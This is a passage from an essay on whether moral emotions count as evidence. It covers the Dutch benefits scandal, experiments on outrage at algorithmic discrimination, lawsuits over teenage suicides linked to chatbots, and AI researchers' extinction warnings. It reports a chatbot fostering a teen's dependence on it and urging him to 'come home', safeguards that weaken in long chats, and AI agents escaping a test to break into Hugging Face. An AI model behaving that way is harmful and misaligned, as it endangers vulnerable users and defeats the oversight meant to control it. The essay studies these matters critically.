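According to Roeser's affectual intuitionism, a moral emotion can itself be a judgement, but the theory leaves open where the values in that judgement come from. Danielsen and Roeser take their answer from the philosopher Soran Reader, who held that important human values derive from most basic needs, meaning the things without which a being is damaged or incomplete. For example, people value trust because they need attachments to others.

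Martha Nussbaum treats emotions as judgements about things that matter to a person's wellbeing and that the person doesn't fully control. Grief is a response to the value of a relationship, and someone who didn't need other people would have nothing to grieve over. Danielsen and Roeser add that emotions involve the body and move people to act. Compassion therefore directs attention to what a family needs. An official who felt it for the mother with the missing receipt would have seen that she needed a home and somebody willing to listen, neither of which appeared in a calculation of what she owed.

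AI systems have no bodies and no needs of this kind, so Danielsen and Roeser conclude that they can't have human values or emotions either. They compare this to Nussbaum's remark that a being that can't die can't be courageous. One might object that an AI system needs data, or may come to need money and power to pursue its goal. They reply that a car needs fuel too, but the need really belongs to the people who want to travel. They add that if an AI system did develop values from its own subgoals, those values would not be moral ones. They therefore think AI should support decisions that affect human values but never replace the people who make them.

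The argument is weakest where it moves from a claim about the origin of values to a claim about who can recognise them. A vet can tell what a snake needs without sharing its needs. Similarly, a simple program could have alerted the tax authority to its own conduct, for example by flagging every demand for more than two months of a family's income. Danielsen and Roeser can answer that a person would first have to care about such families to want the warning. That is a good reason for people to decide what a system should look for, but it doesn't show that the system couldn't detect it.

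The officials in Eindhoven's case had needs, values and emotions, but they still ruined families. Danielsen and Roeser accept that having emotions doesn't guarantee good values. They write that moral emotions can be biased and connected with stereotypes, and that compassion and respect for everyone's dignity have to counteract racist feelings. They recommend emotional deliberation as a safeguard, but that doesn't resolve Hayenhjelm's worry about how anyone can check a moral emotion.

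### What lawyers saw

Some people recognised the injustice early and could defend their conclusion without mentioning compassion. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors that it had acted wrongly towards the CAF 11 families and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the treatment of 232 of the families as disproportionately harsh. Both applied ordinary legal principles, for example that an authority should act carefully and that a sanction should be in proportion to the mistake.

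The warnings changed almost nothing. Palmen's superiors set her advice aside. According to *Ongekend onrecht*, the ministry treated the ombudsman's findings as an isolated case whose problems it had already solved. Officials looked into proportional repayment but kept the old rule. It took a persistent lawyer for the Eindhoven families, Eva González Pérez, as well as journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two stubborn members of parliament, to make the scandal public. The ministry had been given good evidence in 2017, and compassion or indignation might have made its officials act on it.

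The argument from law has a weakness too, because legal reasoning also helped keep the injustice going. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, then abandoned it although parliament hadn't changed the statute. The lawyer Ellen Pasman argued in a 2021 book that the scandal followed from a misreading of the law. She also called the scandal a symptom of "years of neglecting the rule of law", in a passage in the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*.

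District judges later reported that some of them had been uneasy about the outcomes but had followed the higher court. This is probably the best evidence for Danielsen and Roeser's view. The judges' unease was a fitting response to the injustice and could have prompted them to reread the statute, but they treated it as a feeling that a judge has to overcome. They would still have needed legal argument to work out whether the statute itself was harsh or the higher court had misread it.

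On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children of a wronged mother, reaching by argument a conclusion that one might expect to come from sympathy. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, in De Dagelijkse Standaard, sets out the reasoning. The benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so a wrong to the mother didn't automatically make the state liable to her children. But the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires officials to consider children's interests, and officials could have foreseen that the debts would hit the whole family. The tax authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000, some of it rightly, and had seized wages until the mother had €1,359 left of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. The court called the family exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on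 the ruling. The following week, three members of parliament asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### The anger of 2013

In April 2013 the television programme *Brandpunt* showed how gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register briefly, claim rent and healthcare benefits, and leave. The fraud came to about €4 million. Viewers and politicians were furious. Members of parliament demanded tougher enforcement, and the prime minister chaired a new ministerial committee on fraud. The tax authority created the team behind CAF 11 that year.

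Indignation later exposed the injustice, but it was only part of the cause. Parliament had already passed a severe law on social security fraud in 2012, and the tax authority was reclaiming large sums from parents for years well before the broadcast, including 2007 in the Hague case. The government also expected extra enforcement to bring in money, a motive that doesn't depend on anger. Public anger probably explains much of why officials hunted for organised fraud so aggressively after 2013, but it doesn't explain the all-or-nothing rule.

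The anger at the gangs was fitting, since they had stolen public money, but it was a mistake to let that anger justify suspicion of other people. It was based on a report about Bulgarian gangs, which contained no evidence about parents in Eindhoven who had used a particular childminder. The indignation that later led people to expose the scandal had a much better basis, because it came from reading the files of the people concerned and finding that officials had withheld information from them.

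During the pandemic, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, told the chamber that a charity appeal with affected parents had raised over €50,000 for more than 400 families. She called it a scandal that they still needed charity, and said the appeal had helped about as many families in a few weeks as the ministry had in a year, if not more. The ministry could check that claim against its own records, whereas knowing how many Bulgarians had cheated could not have helped anyone check whether a particular family was cheating.

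### Compensation and its errors

Parents wanted more than money. Dutch News' *Good lawyers, jobs and their good names back* (2021) reported that one parent received a letter after nearly nine years stating that she wasn't at fault, and tweeted that the letter was worth far more to her than the €30,000 in compensation. Her reaction supports Danielsen and Roeser's claim that a calculation of losses can miss part of a wrong. If officials had taken the same sum from her through an honest arithmetic error, she would have needed a refund, but not a letter to clear her name.

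The government's first compensation plan was fairly modest. A committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner recommended returning the benefit, adding a quarter of the total and paying €500 for each half-year of distress, according to the tax publisher Nextens. A family that had lost €10,000 and waited five years would have received €17,500, plus expenses. Days after *Ongekend onrecht* appeared, when public indignation was at its height, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim.

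About 69,000 people applied by the end of 2023. By February 2026 the government had recognised and fully assessed just over 43,000, although some 7,400 had objected to the result (Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026)). The recognised parents received more than €40,000 on average. In March about 19,000 parents had also claimed for further harm, such as the loss of a house or job, but only 3,300 had been paid (Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026)). Another 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

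The faster routes are also slow. In September, one foundation was settling about 300 claims a month, but it needed to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). The minister responsible is now Palmen, the lawyer whose advice her superiors had set aside. In October, the government proposed a law with clearer steps and deadlines for the support that municipalities give parents (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

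Generosity may have caused some of the delay. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that real victims waited longer as a result. Palmen (2026) told parliament that she did not recognise this account, and her ministry said that nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file. On the official figures, 62% of applicants were victims, but if *NRC* is right, only about a third were. Neither figure measures how often parents' indignation was fitting, because people could apply for €30,000 without feeling wronged.

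A later case suggests how such mistakes could happen. The ministry paid one family more than €690,000 because it assumed that the tax authority had stopped the mother's benefit without warning. A court has since accepted records of repeated letters asking her for evidence, and concluded that officials had not been biased against her. Auditors checked those records only in 2025, and the family's lawyer expects to appeal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*. If the court is right, the cognitive base of compassion for this family was a false belief, and the letters were a defeater that nobody looked for. The mistake would be similar to the one officials had made about the Eindhoven parents, except that this time the family benefited.

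Compassion is also a poor guide to causes. Danielsen and Roeser write that numerous children were taken away from their families. Around 2,000 children of recognised victims spent time in care, but in 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared the families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely overall. The scandal could still have been the deciding factor in individual families. Roeser (2021), in *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that emotions can cloud our understanding of quantitative information, which includes the number of children in care because of the scandal.

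### Art as a prompt

Danielsen and Roeser propose using art to make people vivid to officials who might otherwise know them only as files and feel no compassion for them. Following Nussbaum, they argue that a work of art leads the imagination from an abstract idea to a particular case, and that the emotions it arouses help people evaluate what they imagine. Artists can also exaggerate a technology that doesn't exist yet, which is hard to do in a risk assessment.

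Danielsen and Roeser's example is *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. A scientist called Mx is writing an encyclopaedia article about the future of vision with help from a language model, which often repeats what she has told it. Mx predicts that human eyes will retreat and that technology will put the same calculated images into everyone's brain. She is delighted, because people will no longer have private points of view to disagree about. Danielsen and Roeser think listeners may feel curiosity or eeriness, and perhaps fear of losing something essential to being human. Through that fear, listeners would recognise how much they value seeing for themselves.

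This is plausible, but the interpretation is their own, and they offer no evidence about how listeners respond. Someone who shared Mx's enthusiasm might enjoy the play as a promise. The play also has little to do with benefits, so it can't show that art would have helped in the Dutch case.

The artist JanIsDeMan worked with young people affected by the scandal on a mural in Utrecht, which was unveiled in May 2026 and deliberately left unfinished. Pasman used Kafka's *The Trial* to describe parents who felt that officials had found them guilty before hearing them. The comparison arouses pity and also identifies what was wrong with the procedure. But both works came after the main facts were public, so they could draw attention to the wrong but not uncover it. Vivid storytelling can also mislead people. The *Brandpunt* broadcast made a real fraud so memorable that officials looked for it in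 the wrong families.

### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

Emotions can also mislead by being too weak. In most of the experiments in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), participants read about a company that hired almost no women because the screener of its job applications rated them lower than men. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others read that it was an algorithm.

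| Participants and question | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 770 Americans: outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers: outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 |
| 458 Americans: outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination (0–100) | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| The same Americans: outrage at the company afterwards (0–100) | 64.5 | 60.2 |

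The first difference is moderate (d = 0.42, a bit less than half a standard deviation). It wasn't statistically significant in the original sample of 240, so the researchers recruited more people, having announced in advance that they would. A larger British study found a smaller effect (d = 0.26). The effect also appeared when the discrimination concerned race or age.

The difference arose largely because participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than a human. When they learned that a company hostile to women had written the program, they were as outraged at it as at a human. They were least outraged when its makers had a good record on equality. But perceived prejudice can't be the full explanation, because describing the algorithm as humanlike led participants to attribute more prejudice to it without increasing their outrage overall.

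Weaker outrage at an algorithm isn't necessarily a mistake. An algorithm can't dislike women, so it may be fitting to be angrier at a man who marks them down because he does. The ratings in an earlier study in the same paper are harder to defend in this way. Participants rated how far the screener had discriminated and treated men and women differently, and gave the algorithm 80 points out of 100 and the human 89, although the text described exactly the same treatment of women in both cases. People who are slower to recognise discrimination by a machine are less likely to complain about it, so a government that relies on complaints will hear of it late.

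The third and fourth rows of the table complicate this. Participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm from the start, and outrage then rose by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the human. The final difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. One explanation for the initial dislike, from *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), is that people feel dehumanised when a machine without a conscience makes a decision that needs one. The paper adds that those who run the machine can avoid guilt by shifting the moral burden onto it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed a system's developer and user more when the explanation for a decision was discriminatory, but they didn't blame the system itself more.

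These experiments used invented cases, mostly about hiring, and Dutch outrage was strong once people knew what officials had done. The experiments are more relevant to the years before that, when a risk score was one of the things that made a family look suspicious and few people outside the tax authority knew it existed. Expertise may not help, since the Norwegian technology workers who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and at the algorithm. That study was small, and Bigman and colleagues hadn't registered it in advance, but it gives some reason to doubt that the people who build such systems would be the first to feel that something was wrong.

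## Sympathy for teenagers harmed by chatbots

Bereaved parents did more than regulators to alert the public to the dangers of chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. Sympathy for these families is fitting whatever caused the deaths, but it is not evidence of whether a chatbot caused them or how often chatbots harm teenagers.

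### What the parents allege

Garcia's suit alleged that Sewell developed a deep relationship with Character.AI's bots and withdrew from his family, and that the service didn't respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents, in the moments before his death he was messaging a bot that told him to "come home" (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). The company denied the allegations and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground (HNGN, *Google and Character.AI to Resolve Multiple Lawsuits Over Teen Safety*, 2026). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the refusal didn't establish any of it.

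In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* noted that the terms were secret and that the settlement still needed court approval. The settlement means a court is unlikely to decide whether the bot contributed to Sewell's death.

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. The following March he told it that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes the exchange from transcripts and court records. His parents say that the chatbot became his "suicide coach". Their complaint, *Raine v.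 OpenAI* (2025), includes claims of defective design and failure to warn.

OpenAI answers that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Both sides could be right about the transcript, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and also produce terrible replies.

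On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. This admission makes the parents' account more credible, though it doesn't show that Adam would have lived if the safeguards had worked.

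The Raines' case has made little visible progress. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated it with 11 others so that one court could handle them all, and paused them until a trial judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that Matthew Raine opposed this. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a later survey of the suits against OpenAI, reports no verdict or settlement in the Raines' case.

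Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned deaths, but only two of the people who died were teenagers. The five were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, Mathias Habib, filed another suit in October 2026. They say he had no history of mental health problems. If that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to use its defence from the Raine case against them.

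Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. A claim that the company misled parents is easier to test than a claim about what caused one boy's death, because it depends largely on what the company said and knew.

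### From testimony to rules

Character Technologies announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits about its treatment of underage users, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. In October 2025, a month after Garcia testified before Congress, the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to discuss its safeguards earlier than planned, and it promised parental controls. The following week it said it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

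Given the timing, the families' stories probably hastened these changes. The changes don't show that the earlier products caused any deaths, since a company facing lawsuits and hearings has reasons to add safeguards even if its products caused none.

Garcia also testified at several hearings on SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots, and campaigned for it with its author, Senator Steve Padilla. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, he referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech" (quoted by TechInformed).

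SB 243 requires companies to have procedures to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users to crisis lines. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Garcia said afterwards, in a statement published by Senator Padilla's office, that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. The law does not guarantee this, because a company's procedures can fail. A reminder also seems unlikely to help a teenager who already knows he is talking to software and prefers it to people.

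Sympathy didn't settle how strict the law should be. Late amendments to SB 243 replaced outside audits with reports by the companies themselves, which led some supporters to stop backing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might in effect ban minors from using such chatbots. Supporters of both bills could cite the same children's deaths, but the bills differed on how much chatbot use by other children the state should be willing to prevent.

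### What 1.2 million people a week means

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people.

The estimate is uncertain because a system that looks for something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose that 0.1% of users show such signs in a week, and that OpenAI's system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag about 640,000 people correctly and 560,000 by mistake, for the same total of 1.2 million. The system can also miss people, including those who hide their plans. OpenAI says that small differences in method could change its figures significantly.

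Even an exact count wouldn't show how ChatGPT affects these people. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. A service with 800 million users will therefore have many suicidal users, whether it helps them, harms them or has no effect.

About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, roughly nine in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar calculation in an interview in September 2025 and said that the company probably hadn't saved those people's lives. But his calculation left out anyone whose life it had saved. Suppose that in one week a chatbot led 50 people to kill themselves and talked 100 others out of it. Deaths would fall from 1,400 to 1,350, but 50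 families could still truthfully say that the chatbot had led a relative to suicide.

The fact that someone used ChatGPT and then died by suicide is therefore very weak evidence against ChatGPT. In the terms used earlier for fear, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because many such deaths would occur whether or not ChatGPT was harmful. A transcript is much better evidence. If a chatbot encouraged a boy to rely on it instead of his brother, the size of its user base doesn't explain that encouragement.

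OpenAI's tests also measure the chatbot's answers rather than their effects on users. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated model's answers passed an automated test, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so ordinary failure rates are probably lower than 9%. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million, which gives over 100,000, would therefore probably overstate how many suicidal people get a bad answer every week. The clinicians who reviewed answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so it is not always clear what a good answer would have been.

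### Evidence of harm and of help

The best trial of whether chatbots can help people tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot designed by researchers at Dartmouth College. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues reported randomly assigning 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting group. Staff monitored the messages and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. The trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot can relieve depression in adults, but it is weak evidence about how ChatGPT affects teenagers who use it alone.

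In a larger experiment the same year, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants largely chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment had no group assigned to go without ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

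In 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues published a survey of about 20,800 American adults that has a similar limitation. People who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than people who didn't, but this may be because depressed people turn to chatbots more often.

Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by making delusions worse. This supports the claim that chatbots harm some vulnerable people, but it doesn't show how many, because doctors could record only what patients mentioned. The records also described patients whom chatbots seemed to have helped.

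Many young people say that chatbots help them. Ryan McBain and colleagues' 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those had found the advice helpful. Adam Raine might also have said that ChatGPT helped him, since he thought of it as a friend.

None of these studies measured deaths by suicide, and an ordinary trial would be too small to detect an effect on them. To detect a 20% change in a rate of nine deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow roughly eight million people for a year and keep half of them away from chatbots. Studies of attempts or hospital visits would need fewer people. Character.AI's decision to exclude minors may help, because researchers could compare 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it. The evidence so far doesn't show whether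 chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

### One child or three million

Many psychologists would expect the parents' stories to influence people far more than any of these figures. Their best-known evidence is a set of 2007 experiments by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. Participants earned $5 for filling in a survey and could give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph. Others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. In one experiment the researchers first taught half of the participants that people usually give more to a single identified victim.

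| Average donation | Without the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| To Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| To people described by statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The difference in the first column is called the identifiable victim effect. The lesson almost removed it by making people less generous to Rokia, while donations to the other victims hardly changed. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 to Rokia when they read only about her, $1.14 when they read only the statistics, and $1.43 to Rokia when they read both.

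These results are a problem for anyone who wants to correct sympathy by adding statistics. If they apply to chatbots, a senator who hears that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning may care less about Adam Raine without caring more about the 1.2 million.

Later research suggests the effect is much weaker. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. With an effect of that size, there is about a 53% chance that a randomly chosen person who reads about one victim will give more than a randomly chosen person who reads statistics, compared with 50% if there were no effect. They found stronger effects for a photograph of a single poor child who wasn't to blame.

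In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. They also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones. Participants in the 2023 study made only hypothetical donations, so the failure to replicate isn't conclusive. But it is no longer safe to assume that people overreact to the Raines just because Adam has a name and a face.

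People's insensitivity to numbers is a more serious problem. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Maier and his co-authors suggest that this insensitivity may explain some results that psychologists had attributed to naming the victim.

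The feeling may not be as fixed as the bird example suggests. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found in 2011 that people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one, but only when they expected to be asked for a donation. Some people apparently suppress compassion when they fear it will cost them money. Whatever the explanation, someone moved by Adam's story probably wouldn't be ten times as moved by ten such stories, so the strength of the sympathy is almost no evidence of how many teenagers are at risk.

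### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks weaknesses like these disqualify empathy as a guide to policy. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he defines empathy as feeling what one believes another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight that shows one person vividly, leaves everyone else in the dark and tends to point at people we already care about.

One of his examples is an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment to make her more comfortable. They could move her ahead of children with greater need. About three-quarters of those who had tried to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those who had tried to stay objective.

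Bloom also imagines a vaccine that makes one little girl very ill. People who see her suffer want to stop the vaccinations, even if a dozen other children would die as a result, because nobody can empathise with children who can't yet be identified. Chatbots could present the same problem. If ChatGPT persuades a girl to talk to her mother and the girl is alive a year later, there is no lawsuit, her mother doesn't testify before the Senate, and the girl may not know what would have happened otherwise.

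Bloom favours compassion, which for him means caring about people and wanting them to do well without sharing their pain. Sympathy doesn't require sharing anyone's pain either, so it is closer to compassion than to the empathy he criticises. But sympathy can single out one child just as empathy does, so his criticism still applies to it. For example, a legislator might think only about Garcia's son without sharing her grief.

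A better reply from sympathy's defenders is that people have to notice a harm before they can count it, and sympathy for a few people can help them notice it. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and access to their conversations, yet it published its estimate only after the Raines had sued. The case for SB 243 also started from individual children. From July 2027, the law will require companies to report every year on their procedures for users with suicidal thoughts and on how often they refer users to crisis services. Sympathy also helped in the Dutch benefits scandal, where people who looked closely at a few families found a rule that was ruining thousands.

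Sympathy can also reveal a kind of harm that the existing categories omit. Mathias Habib's mother said that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her after her son asked it about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). A test that scores each answer separately would miss that failure, since every answer could be acceptable and his parents would still know nothing. Her testimony is a good reason to ask whether a company should tell parents, though the question is hard because some teenagers would stop confiding in anyone if they expected the company to do so.

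Bloom can accept all of this, since it shows only that sympathy is a good way to start an inquiry, not that it should decide the result. His critics can also use stories of people whom chatbots helped to balance stories of harm. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. They may be wrong about the cause, just as grieving parents may be, and people who chose to use Replika aren't typical students. But a committee that heard from some of them as well as from Garcia would be more likely to remember that a ban could also lead to deaths. This would help counter the affect heuristic, which makes people who are horrified by a chatbot likely to underestimate its benefits.

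### Grave or frequent

Sympathy gives good support to the judgement that what happened to these families is grave. If OpenAI or Character Technologies knew that its safeguards could fail a suicidal child and didn't warn parents, sympathy also supports the judgement that the company wronged them. That judgement would need evidence about what the company knew, but not about how many people died. A company can wrong one boy even if its product saves a hundred others, because their benefit doesn't protect him and he never agreed to take the risk for them.

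Sympathy doesn't support the claim that deaths linked to chatbots are frequent. Lawyers look for families with disturbing transcripts, reporters choose the most disturbing of those, and a parent whose child was helped has no reason to contact a lawyer or a reporter. The number of lawsuits can rise because deaths have become more common or because more parents have learned that they can sue.

How much this matters depends on the rule. Programming a chatbot to give suicidal teenagers a crisis line number costs very little, so one credible case is enough to justify requiring it. Outside audits cost more, but uncertainty about how often chatbots fail is a reason to pay for them. California dropped its audit requirement when it amended SB 243. Barring all minors from chatbots would take away a source of advice that about one in eight young Americans in McBain's survey had used, and nobody yet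 knows whether it would prevent more suicides than it caused.

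## AI researchers' alarm as evidence of danger

Unlike bereaved parents, who can describe what a chatbot wrote to their child, AI researchers who warn of human extinction fear something that hasn't happened. If it did happen, nobody would survive to check who had been right. An outsider who wants to know how strongly the researchers' alarm suggests danger has no record of past cases to consult, so they have to ask where the alarm came from.

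### From one sentence to a resignation

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it.

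Employees of the leading AI companies published a longer letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,200 people signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

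On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but added that current models do not pose that threat. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic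 had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Others soon joined them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In a BBC interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

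The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) slightly changes the researchers' warnings by giving their estimate as more than 10% "this decade". Hubinger had given that probability for a period that runs to 2036, and Coxon had given the earlier date without a probability.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate at one extreme and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% at the other. In 2024 LeCun argued that it was too early to worry about controlling superhuman AI, because nobody had the beginnings of a design for a system cleverer than a house cat. That remark is harder to defend after what AI agents did in July 2026. His stronger argument is that language models don't understand the physical world well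 enough to become superintelligent, and that engineers could build safe objectives into whatever design replaces them.

A person can doubt that AI will exterminate humanity and still be alarmed about AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but argued that unreliable AI in the wrong hands was a nearer danger than superintelligence.

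Lists of such figures also mix answers to different questions. Christiano appears on this one at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

### How common the worry is

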